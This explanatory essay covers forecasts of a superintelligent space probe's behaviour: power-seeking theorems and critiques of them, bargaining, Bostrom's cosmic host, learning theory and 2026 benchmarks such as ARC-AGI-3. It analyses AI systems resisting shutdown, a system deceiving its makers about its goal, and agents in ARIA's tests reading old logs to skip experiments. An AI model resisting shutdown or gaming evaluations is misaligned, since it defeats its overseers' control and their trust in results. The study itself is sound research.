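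The general setting is a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. The agent collects a reward in each state and may discount later rewards. Suppose one action opens up a set of possible futures that includes a relabelled copy of every future a second action opens up, and the agent can reach those futures only through these two actions. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second.

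The proof takes each arrangement that makes "off" the best end and swaps the values of "off" and the telescope, which makes staying on best. Different arrangements always turn into different ones, so staying on is best in at least as many arrangements as "off" is. The theorem guarantees only this comparison. The three-quarters figure comes from counting the arrangements in this particular case.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to achieve goals from there:

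$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\big].$$

$V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards, $R(s)$ is the reward for the current state, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. The average runs over the possible reward functions $R$, and the fraction converts a total into an amount per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a system that is off has a power of 1/2. One that is on and can choose any of the three ends has a power of 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three draws.

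An agent that cares only about its next step has no use for distant options. If it cares instead about its average reward over an endless future, most rearrangements of its rewards among states make it best not to end up in any given single state, such as "off". Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. Most ways of rewarding the game's states have nothing to do with its score, yet most would still make it best to avoid immediate death. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is not the best course for most reward functions. This is possible because power is an average across goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly can raise it even when most do not benefit.

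The theorem assumes an agent that always acts optimally, and it counts every rearrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, which makes some arrangements more likely than others. They also only conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later extended the result to any procedure that decides by the expected utility of outcomes, even if it does not always choose the best one. The small example suggests why optimal action isn't needed, since a system that chose one of the four ends at random would also stay on three times in four. But *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the extended result to trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

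### Whether "most goals" describes a real system

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these results fall well short of supporting the conclusions people draw from them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

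The formula for the bonus gives a rough idea of how much such scruples matter. If resisting the off switch harmed something the system cared about, and that harm lowered the value of resisting by a quarter of the scale, the system would resist in only half of the draws. If the harm lowered it by half the scale, the system would resist in 27%. Greater ability reduces the engineering effort needed to acquire resources, as Bostrom could point out with the self-copying spacecraft, but it doesn't weaken a scruple, because the weight of a scruple depends on the system's values.

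Thorstad also objects to the counting itself. He replaces the single off state in Turner and colleagues' example with Dreamland, a large network of states that a system can move around in freely but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that going in is best for most goals. One possible response is that makers could deal with a dangerous system by telling it about Dreamland. Another is that a sophisticated system would value all the sheep-counting states about equally and treat going in much like being off. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second response, but anyone who gives it can no longer argue that systems will avoid the off switch because it leads to only one state.

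This objection works against the counting argument but not against Omohundro's example of the chess robot. The robot avoids being switched off because it could no longer play chess, and it couldn't play chess in Dreamland either, however many states Dreamland has. A forecaster therefore does better to ask whether a goal requires the system to keep running, for how long, and how much material it takes, than to count states.

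Trained systems may not resemble random draws at all. Thorstad points out that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. We can learn from the rearrangements only if we believe that slightly different training could easily have produced them. The known mistakes of simple trained systems don't look like random rearrangements. One program, rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, came to value the keys too, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Both programs ended up valuing something close to what the training rewarded. The key collector erred in the direction that convergence would suggest, since it kept gathering a means after it had enough, but it is only one case.

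Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because it was told to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Its answer is evidence that a system can understand what people mean, but only weak evidence of what a system would do. Turner and colleagues' reply to the general point is that even designers who are trying may find it hard to choose a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

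Thorstad also reports a criticism from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who accepts that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open but doubts that disempowering people would do that. Gallow argues that a system would have fewer options if it had fewer other agents to deal with, and that preferring to keep options open isn't the same as preferring to make them as secure as possible.

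In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is right in the thesis. He notes that Gallow and Thorstad mainly show that it lacks support and don't claim to have disproved it. He models an agent with "most goals" as an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities are drawn at random, from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance and excludes no assignment of utilities. He concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may be of little use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of two options offers more power without knowing the agent's goal.

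In a hypothetical case, a system could end up in any of ten states. A cautious plan guarantees it a choice between two of them. A bold plan gives it a 50% chance of choosing freely among all ten, and otherwise it gets one at random. If only one state would satisfy the system, the bold plan succeeds 55% of the time. The cautious plan is better only if that state is one of its two, so the bold plan is better for 80% of such goals. If nine of the ten states would satisfy the system, the cautious plan always succeeds, while the bold plan fails 5% of the time. Which plan is better for most goals therefore depends on how many states would satisfy the system, even when the goals are spread evenly across the states.

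The disagreement disappears if the bold plan is certain to work, because for any goal, a free choice among all ten ends is at least as good as a choice between two of them. This fits Tarsney's other conclusion, that convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The forecast is therefore more reliable in the situation people fear most than for the ordinary choices a system would face on the way there.

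Tarsney isn't sure whether it will be hard to train undesirable tendencies out of AI systems. He argues that if AI systems seek power by default, nobody should be extremely confident before a system's first use that training has removed this tendency. So designers can treat the thesis as a reason to check for power-seeking, even though it doesn't predict how often they will find it.

### Other agents

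So far we have assumed that the system is the only agent in its environment. If it meets another agent, some of the five aims change. Omohundro pointed out in his talk that a system might deter attackers by coming to value retribution for its own sake, even when retaliating harms it, and letting them see this. Bostrom suggested that a system might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trade with it. In both cases the system changes its final goals, which it would otherwise have reason to protect.

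Rivals can also exploit inconsistency. Omohundro describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person could travel in circles forever while a rival charged for each leg. He concluded that powerful systems will remove their inconsistencies, because a system that can modify itself will consider weaknesses nobody has exploited yet. Bostrom was more cautious, noting that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses all bets, loses little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent. How much consistency to expect therefore depends on whether the system deals with rivals who could exploit its inconsistencies.

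Some results about bargaining hold whatever the two sides want. Suppose two systems both want 100 tonnes of ice. The stronger would win a fight seven times in ten, and a fight would do each side as much harm as losing 10 tonnes. Fighting is then worth 60 tonnes on average to the stronger side and 20 to the weaker, so any division that gives the stronger side between 60 and 80 tonnes is better for both. To agree on such a division, however, each side has to know something about the other. If each believes it would win seven times in ten, each holds out for at least 60 tonnes and no division will satisfy both. Each also needs a reason to expect the other to keep the bargain.

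Bostrom says that we understand little about the general case. A superintelligence that can't rule out others like it faces strategic considerations that may substantially qualify his list of aims.

### Whether the strong usually leave the weak alone

One hopeful argument about powerful AI systems draws on the natural world, where species and human groups with conflicting interests seldom wipe each other out. Some help each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk near their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves seem to find rodents more easily among the monkeys. Others, such as people and jellyfish, mostly avoid each other. Most, such as people and plankton, ignore each other. On this view, an AI system whose goals conflict with ours would probably treat us in one of these ways too. Its greater ability would make it easier to destroy us, but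 also easier to cooperate with us or avoid us, so there is no reason to expect these outcomes to occur in different proportions.

The evidence gives good reason to think that conflicting goals do not automatically lead to war. Fighting uses up resources, and even a very weak opponent can do damage when desperate. But the proportions come from a poor sample. Many of the pairs of species are like people and plankton, who have little to fight over, and a survey of species alive today leaves out the ones that others have destroyed. The better comparison is with cases where the weaker party occupies something the stronger one wants. For example, people felled rainforests for timber and farmland without any hostility towards the animals that lived there.

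Greater ability need not reduce the resources each strategy takes by the same proportion. If destroying a rival takes 100 units and avoiding it takes 10, avoidance is the sensible choice. If greater ability cuts those figures to 1 and 5, destruction becomes the better choice. Ability also changes how valuable the weaker party is to the stronger one. People protect bees because nobody has a good substitute for them as pollinators, but a superintelligence might be able to build one.

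Peace doesn't guarantee the weaker side much. Suppose the stronger system would win a fight over the 100 tonnes of ice 99 times in 100 and would lose only a tenth of a tonne in damage. It would still prefer a deal to a fight if the deal left it at least 98.9 tonnes, so the weaker side could hope for 1.1 at most. Anyone who calls this a tolerable equilibrium needs evidence from outside the bargaining that the weaker side can live on 1.1 tonnes.

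### Bostrom's cosmic host

It is harder to reason about other agents when nobody has observed any. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in note form, Bostrom (2024) argues that humanity probably shares the cosmos with far more powerful beings, which he calls the cosmic host. The host could include advanced civilisations, which almost certainly exist elsewhere if the universe is infinite or large enough. It could also include whoever is running our simulation, if we live in one, as well as gods and superintelligences that people build later. Bostrom suggests that these beings might share norms, either because advanced minds tend towards the same values or because they find ways to coordinate. If they do, he thinks we would have moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligence that respects those norms.

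A host could influence a system without any contact between them. For example, a distant civilisation might rule over creatures that the system cares about but can never reach. The civilisation could predict how such a system would behave, and treat the creatures better if it predicts cooperation. If the system works out that the civilisation does this, it has a reason to cooperate.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a LessWrong post, asks whether any of this is testable. It argues that Bostrom needs better grounds for his assumptions about what motivates advanced AI systems, whether aliens are rational and inclined to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. His case that a host exists somewhere is the firmest part, since it draws on several independent possibilities. But the host will affect what the system does only if its members agree on norms, the system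 can work out what these are, the host's conduct depends on the system's, and the system cares about the result. If the host's existence and each of these four conditions has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 33%. Even if all five hold, the forecaster would not know what the norms require.

Bostrom allows that the host's members may be in conflict. One member might reward a system for spreading to other stars while another punishes it for doing so. Without evidence about which kinds of members are more common or more powerful, the system would have no reason to favor spreading or avoid it.

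One idea in the draft does not depend on knowing the host. Bostrom observes that human values can be satisfied with modest resources. Most people would much prefer a certainty of one galaxy to a 1% chance of a hundred, while an agent that valued each extra galaxy equally would be indifferent. He suspects that a host would care more about whether a new system cooperates than about what it wants, and that systems with easily satisfied goals would be easier to live alongside. The bargaining example partly supports him, since two systems that each need only 30 tonnes of ice have nothing to fight about, whoever they are.

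### The probe's first years

Even if the makers of the probe are unsure what the system will want when it lands, they can forecast some of what it will do. Most projects that take decades need power and a working memory, so the system will probably protect its electricity supply and keep spare copies of its data.

The size of the job determines whether it will also multiply its machines. Suppose it arrives with ten machines, which can either work on the project or spend four years copying themselves. A telescope that needs 1,000 machine-years of work would take the original ten a century. If the machines double four times first, the system has 160 of them after 16 years and finishes the telescope a little over six years later. Doubling a fifth time would delay it slightly. The same schedule is best for a mine or a garden that needs as much work. The original machines could finish a job of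 20 machine-years in two years, so copying them first would only delay it. Doubling saves time whenever the remaining work would take the existing machines more than eight years, provided there is enough metal.

Early success may not show the makers that the system has the right goal. If a system that wants the telescope and one that wants something equally large would both spend the first 16 years copying machines, the makers cannot use reports of new machines to tell which one they have. If they were 90% sure of the goal at launch, they should still be 90% sure after 16 years of good reports. To learn more, they would have to ask for something that only a system with the right goal would do, such as grinding a small test mirror while machines are still scarce. A system that wanted to deceive them might grind the mirror too, but doing so would take time it could have spent copying machines.

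The makers' orders should also include one to switch off. If the system wants only the telescope, it has a reason to ignore that order until the telescope is working. The makers can try to train it to value obedience, and the table of four endings suggests this could work if obedience matters enough to it. But they must judge before launch whether the training succeeded, because an order from Earth takes more than four years to arrive, and the system may have doubled its machines by then.

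The system might first notice other agents through their machinery, as in Arbital's example of the alien machine. The makers can predict that both sides would lose something in a fight, and that a latecomer may find the best metal already taken. To predict whether the two sides will reach a deal, the makers would need to know how strong the other party is, what it wants and whether it keeps its word. They can investigate this before launch if the other party is a probe from a rival nation on Earth. Otherwise, they can only give the system instructions for finding out.

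## Estimating how well a system learns a world nobody has described to it

The forecast that the probe's system will guard its power supply and copy its machines assumes the system can work out how to do both on a planet it has never seen. Nobody can tell it beforehand which rocks hold metal or what the dust does to a bearing, and how much it achieves in fifty years depends on how fast it finds out. Mathematicians have a theory of learning in unknown worlds, and since the spring of 2026 researchers have also had measurements of AI systems learning in such worlds, though ones much smaller than a planet.

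### One score for every computable world

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a single number for how well an agent copes with worlds it knows nothing about. They defined the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. Each environment $\mu$ takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

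The agent doesn't know which environment it is in. It has to find out from what it observes, and it gains or loses reward as it learns. The formula has no terms for reasoning, memory or curiosity, but an agent without them would do badly in most of the worlds in the sum.

Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. This is impossible for much the same reason that no program can tell whether every other program will stop. Hutter had earlier described an agent that gets the highest possible score by considering every computable hypothesis, but it would need unlimited computing power. The length of a description, and so the score, also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that with a bad enough choice of language, Hutter's agent gets nearly the lowest possible score.

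Even with a sensible language, simple worlds account for most of the score. Suppose there were only two worlds, with descriptions of 3 and 6 bits. An agent that earns 1 in the simpler world and nothing in the other scores 0.125, while an agent that earns 0.8 in both scores 0.1125, although most people would call the second agent more adaptable. A world with a 20-bit description can change the score by at most one millionth. A system could therefore come close to the maximum score and still fail on the planet where the probe lands.

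### Why no learner does well everywhere

Legg and Hutter had to give simple worlds more weight, because an average that weighted all worlds equally would not distinguish a highly intelligent system from one that chose at random. David Wolpert proved versions of this "no free lunch" result in the 1990s, including one for search with William Macready.

Suppose the system can dig at four spots, each of which either holds metal or doesn't, so there are 16 possible patterns. The system digs at three spots and predicts the fourth. Whatever it has found, exactly two patterns still fit, one with metal at the fourth spot and one without. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

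However, metal usually lies in seams. If neighbouring spots match nine times in ten, a system that expects the fourth spot to resemble the third will be right 90% of the time, while one that expects neighbours to differ will be right only 10% of the time. Both have the same data and may have the same computing power. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from their starting assumptions, one of which happens to fit the planet.

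A preference for simple explanations is an assumption of the same kind. After ten green lights in a row, "always green" and "green ten times, then red" fit equally well. If the first takes 5 bits to write down and the second takes 10, another green light gets 32 times as much weight as a red one.

The result therefore does not imply that learning a new planet is hopeless. A forecast depends on which assumptions the system carries and the reasons to expect them to hold there. The reasons are excellent for physics, because the same laws have held everywhere anyone has looked. They are weaker for geology, and assumptions about living things on another world are hardly more than guesses.

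Another reason no learner can reliably succeed in some worlds is that it may have stopped working by the time it learns what is dangerous. Two planets might look the same from above, but on one the brown dust is harmless and the white dust eats through seals, while on the other the reverse is true. If a probe must land in one dust or the other, no agent controlling it can do better than even odds across the two planets.

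### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) began a long dispute about how much good assumptions could let someone learn from a little evidence. In the story, stars across the galaxy brighten and dim, one every second, in a pattern timed to reach Earth. People, whose average IQ is 140 on today's scale, receive about 4.2 million bits in a month and a half, and then nothing for ten years. They discover that the bits form a grid, and one theory holds that the grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. To check that the theorists are not fooling themselves, someone occasionally shows bright students only the first 32 of the 256 rows and tests how well the students' ideas predict the rest. A second grid then arrives, which fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and discredits the main rival theory.

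Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his data. A superintelligence with a webcam, he wrote, would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as the leading one. He added that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends. He accepted that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much, but argued that the limit is very high. Each new bit can be expected to remove at most half of the probability left on the remaining hypotheses. By that standard three frames are plenty, since an uncompressed colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels is about 7.4 million bits, and one reader reckoned that the known laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits.

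A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed this at length, taking it to mean that the system would rate Newton's law of gravity highly after three frames. Under Newton's law, masses attract each other. Two apples side by side in a video fall at the same rate and don't approach each other, so they seem to count against the law. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In a vacuum, each apple would move roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives a figure about ten times smaller, apparently having forgotten to divide the force by the mass, but no webcam could detect either distance.) To explain the fall with Newton's law, the system would have to suppose that an object some $10^{25}$ times heavier than the apple lies out of view.

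The system would have simpler explanations available. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is an awkward example for a critic, because Einstein started from much the same thought in 1907, when he noticed that a person in a closed box cannot tell steady acceleration from gravity. A system that lists this possibility has made some progress towards inventing general relativity, though it has no more evidence for the theory than before.

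The distinction between inventing a theory and having evidence for it settles much of the argument. Write $N$ for Newton's theory, $E$ for Einstein's and $D$ for the video. Then

$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(N\mid D)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid N)}.$$

For an apple that falls one metre, the two theories differ by roughly a billionth of a metre, while a pixel covers about a millimetre. Both theories therefore predict the same pixels, so the last fraction is 1 and the video does not change the odds. Several readers thought the starting odds for relativity might be good. They argued that Einstein's equations are short to write for someone who has spent lifetimes on curved geometry, and look complicated only to people who learned Newton first. Others answered that relativity seems natural to someone who already knows how light behaves, as Einstein did, and that three frames do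 not provide that knowledge.

Readers also argued about what else an image contains. In sunlight, a good enough sensor would detect the dark lines that hydrogen leaves in the spectrum, which are a strong clue to the physics of atoms. A webcam loses these lines because it adds up all the light in three broad bands. Another reader described a megabyte of readings from a piece of machinery. Anyone could find enough regularity in the file to compress it and still not know whether a given number was a temperature or a distance. A hypothesis that explains a video has to include the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics, which makes it much longer than a kilobyte.

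titotal had one more objection. The pictures of an apple and of grass in the essay, which readers had been invited to study, came from computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither theory of gravity. Anyone who deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Yudkowsky's claim, as he wrote it, is probably defensible, since a very capable mathematician could have general relativity on a list of possible theories. But the list would be so long that nobody could rely on any one entry. Astronomers needed centuries of observations of Mercury and photographs taken during an eclipse to move the theory to the top. From this, titotal concluded that observations must suit the question, and that someone often has to build special equipment to get them.

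*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, a LessWrong essay, defends a more careful version of a position close to Yudkowsky's. It argues that practice in a domain is useful only because it reveals how the domain works. Someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre is a good first move without playing a game. A reader objected that an expert cannot master a particular pinball table from a photograph, because the photograph doesn't show the worn bumpers and the slight unevenness of the surface. The expert would still have to play some balls, though far fewer than a beginner. The reply was that someone must indeed gather the facts about one table, but that the laws of physics are different because traces of them turn up in nearly all data. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, found its answers in data that biologists already had.

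Both are right about their own examples, and the probe's system needs both kinds of knowledge. It can bring the laws of physics from Earth, but it has to learn the details of the planet by observing it, as it would with the pinball table.

### Five worlds with invented laws

*Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a test of whether present-day AI models can discover rules they could not have read about. Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built a system called Albert at ARIA and put it into five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules, all invented for the test, and none of them hold on Earth.

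ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a team of AI agents with separate jobs. An Explorer makes the first observations. A Theorist then proposes several hypotheses with an experiment for each, a Director picks one experiment, and a Technician carries it out using the three to six instruments the world provides. When the records get too long, a Chronicler condenses them. The cycle repeats until the Director decides the theory is complete or until 24 hours have passed.

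| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | No more than 3 of 5 in any of them | No more than 3 of 5 in any of them |

In ecology, genetics and physics, there were some rules that no model ARIA tested worked out. But scores rose steeply across the models released in the preceding six months, and if a model works out even one complete set of invented rules, that is evidence against the view that such models can only recombine what they have read.

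The scoring was generous. Each model had three attempts at each world, and only the best one counted. A model with an even chance of finding each of five rules would average 2.5 rules per attempt, but its best of three attempts would average about 3.4. ARIA also didn't deduct points for false rules, so a theory with three true statements and ten false ones would have scored the same as one with just the three true ones. The probe, however, will land only once, and a false belief about what the ground can bear could end the mission.

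In early runs, some agents tried to read logs of earlier attempts, where they could reach them, instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. ARIA considers this sensible for a capable agent, because old logs are good evidence, but it spoiled the comparison, and the team had to block access to the files. Albert's designers had pictured an environment of instruments and samples but overlooked the files. A forecaster listing what the probe's system could learn from should expect to miss sources too. For example, the system could learn a great deal about the local weather from the wreck of an earlier probe.

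### Games without instructions

The best-known measurements come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, and an AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers rejected levels that a player pressing keys at random would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

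The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, but they relied on ideas that almost everyone has, such as that objects persist, bounce and fall, and that some objects pursue goals. In terms of the no-free-lunch result, they chose worlds that suit human assumptions.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If a typical successful human finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI system takes $a$, the system earns

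$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A system that takes 40 actions where the human took 20 earns a quarter of the credit for that level. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, a system that takes twice as many actions as the human on the first three and never finishes the fourth scores $\tfrac{1+2+3}{15}\times\tfrac14$, or 10%. Time spent thinking does not lower the score.

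*ARC-AGI-3* had ten people try each game and required only that at least two of them finish it, so "Humans can solve 100% of the environments" doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the 25 public games, which are the easier ones.

When the games came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5% on the 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. A system would score about that if it finished the first of five levels at human speed in four of the games and failed everything else. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around an AI model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes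 and carries out its actions.

With the foundation's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down from one move to the next. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its private reasoning, and when the record gets too long, it condenses the record instead of losing part of it. Users can also set how much reasoning a model does, and the foundation tested Astra at six settings.

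| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra hardly benefits from extra reasoning when its memory is intact. Without that memory, it uses part of its reasoning to work out the same game again. OpenAI had noticed this in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing those two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses itself and now reports both results. The Standard result is the right one for comparing companies' models.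 The other is a closer guide to what a system will do in the field, since a probe sent to another star would keep its memory between moves.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize's staff, who had expected that even an AI system able to finish the games would need to explore much more than a person. They found that models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

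Part of the rise since March may come from practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games and train a model on them, and reports signs of such training on the two earlier ARC tests. While working on an unlabelled grid of numbers, one model named the colours that those tests assign to the numbers, although nobody had told it which colours they used. The 55 test games are deliberately different from the public ones, so this kind of practice helps less, but it can still help.

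### Keeping the theory as a program

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up for each game, which suggests that how a learner records its discoveries matters. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Its harness makes the AI model write its theory of the game as a computer program that predicts what the screen will show after each action. The harness runs the program against every move so far and reports each mistake. Once the program fits, the model can use it to search for a plan without making any real moves. The model then carries out the plan one action at a time, and the harness stops it at the first observation that the program failed to predict.

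With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, against 58.7% with its usual coding tools. *ARC-AGI-3* warns against treating scores on the public games as a sign of general ability. In one early trial, a harness built with knowledge of some public games raised a model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues got more informative results by removing parts of their harness and testing Claude Opus 4.8 on ten of the hardest public games.

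| Version of the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for plans inside the program | 59.2% |
| Theory in ordinary prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No stop when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The last row shows the largest loss. In one game the model had assumed it could refuel at the same station twice. Without the forced stop, it continued for 42 actions after the first sign of trouble, returned to the empty station and ran out of energy. The check against past moves prevents a subtler mistake, which is making a change that explains the current level but no longer fits earlier ones. In a game with mirrors, one such change cut the program's agreement with past observations from 97.7% to 65.2%.

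ARIA found much less benefit from extra software in a separate test, where Albert had to mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material while paying for every experiment. Letting Albert write code or keep advice from earlier runs made surprisingly little difference. The contrast is probably due to the tasks. Albert had to find a single good mixture and could save only general advice, whereas a player of an unknown game has to remember exact rules over hundreds of moves and combine them later.

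Zeng and colleagues also tried a larger world, MazeBench, which has 256 connected rooms and 100 hidden gems. In 36 hours, GPT-6 Astra with their harness found 33 gems and visited 139 rooms, slightly more than the median of the 50 best human players. It learned early on that a player on ice slides until something stops it, and used the rule in a new room about 25,000 actions later. The same model had nearly perfect scores on the small games with a suitable harness, but in MazeBench it missed two thirds of the gems.

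### How people learn the same games

A score doesn't show how a player came to understand a game. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They collected 144 successful games from 64 people and compared them with published records from AI models.

Both groups used knowledge from outside the game, people in about 26% of their games and models in 22% of theirs. One person took an object for a teleporting pipe from the Mario games and dropped the idea when it didn't work, and a model recognised the pattern of peg solitaire. People correctly described 4% of the rules before those rules had ever come into effect, and models with good harnesses did so for 7 to 11%. So even these games, which the designers made as novel as they could, are partly familiar to anyone who has seen other games.

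When people acted to gain information, they had no particular idea to test about 41% of the time, compared with 11% for the models. People also settled for rough descriptions, such as "it follows me", in half of their games, while the models did so in one game in seven and otherwise recorded exact distances and timings. Liu and colleagues caution that models write down more of their reasoning, which makes their precision and their mistakes easier to see. Another AI model did much of the labelling, though the samples the researchers checked by hand were almost all correct.

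A system can keep an exact record of a grid of 4,096 cells. But a cubic metre of coarse sand holds around a billion grains, and a system that tried to record each one would have no time for its other work. Liu and colleagues mention the "big world hypothesis", the idea that a world can be far too complex for any agent inside it to model completely. In such a world the learner has to decide what to leave out, which the small games barely test. Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests include hidden causes, delayed effects and rules that defy common sense.

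Michael Hla hid knowledge from a learner in another way, by training a language model on text from before 1900. A tester can ask such a model about physics that nobody had yet published. The model would have far more evidence to work from than three frames of an apple. By 1900 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory doesn't explain, and Michelson and Morley had failed to detect any effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light. If the model arrived at relativity, that would show that the theory could be worked out from evidence already in print, provided that the training text contained no later prefaces or misdated books and the questions contained no hints. A failure would be weak evidence about a superintelligence, since much less text survives from before 1900 than today's models learn from.

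### From a small world to a planet

Someone who knew the answer designed each of these worlds. ARC-AGI-3 contains only games that at least two people finished, whereas a planet may not contain the metal a system is looking for. The game rules don't involve chance, the screen waits while the player thinks, and a player who gets stuck can restart the level. ARC Prize itself says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra has human-level general intelligence.

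A world with more rules is harder to learn, even if nothing else changes. With five rules, there are ten pairs that might affect each other, and an experimenter can test every one. With 500 rules, there are 124,750 pairs, which would take 342 years to test at one a day. The learner must guess which pairs matter, so its success depends more on its assumptions as the world gets larger.

The measurements still help with the forecast because they set a lower bound. Systems that exist in 2026 already learn small, regular worlds in fewer steps than most people. A superintelligence should do at least as well, and anyone who expects the probe's system to be helpless without instructions has to explain why it would be worse at this than Astra. The measurements can't set an upper bound or show how fast performance falls as worlds grow. The drop from nearly perfect scores in the small games to a third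 of the gems in MazeBench is a single comparison between very different tasks.

The probe's makers can sort what the system has to learn by what would slow the learning. The system already knows the laws of physics when it arrives. It has to measure local facts such as the thickness of the air, but most of these measurements take hours or days. Learning takes longer when the system has to wait for something to happen on the planet. Suppose it needs a durable cement, has 40 candidate mixtures, and must leave each outside for two years to be sure it lasts. Testing them one after another would take 80 years, but testing them all at once would take two. A more intelligent system might need to test only five, but it would still have to leave each outside for two years unless it could find a faster test it trusted.

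The system could often save time by finding an old record of events, much as Albert's agents looked for old logs. If dust storms come about twice a year, the system has to observe roughly 25 of them to know their frequency to within 20%, which takes over twelve years. But each storm may leave a layer in the ground, and a system that thinks of digging could count a thousand layers in an afternoon. The makers cannot assume such a record exists, so they should forecast a range from an afternoon to twelve years.

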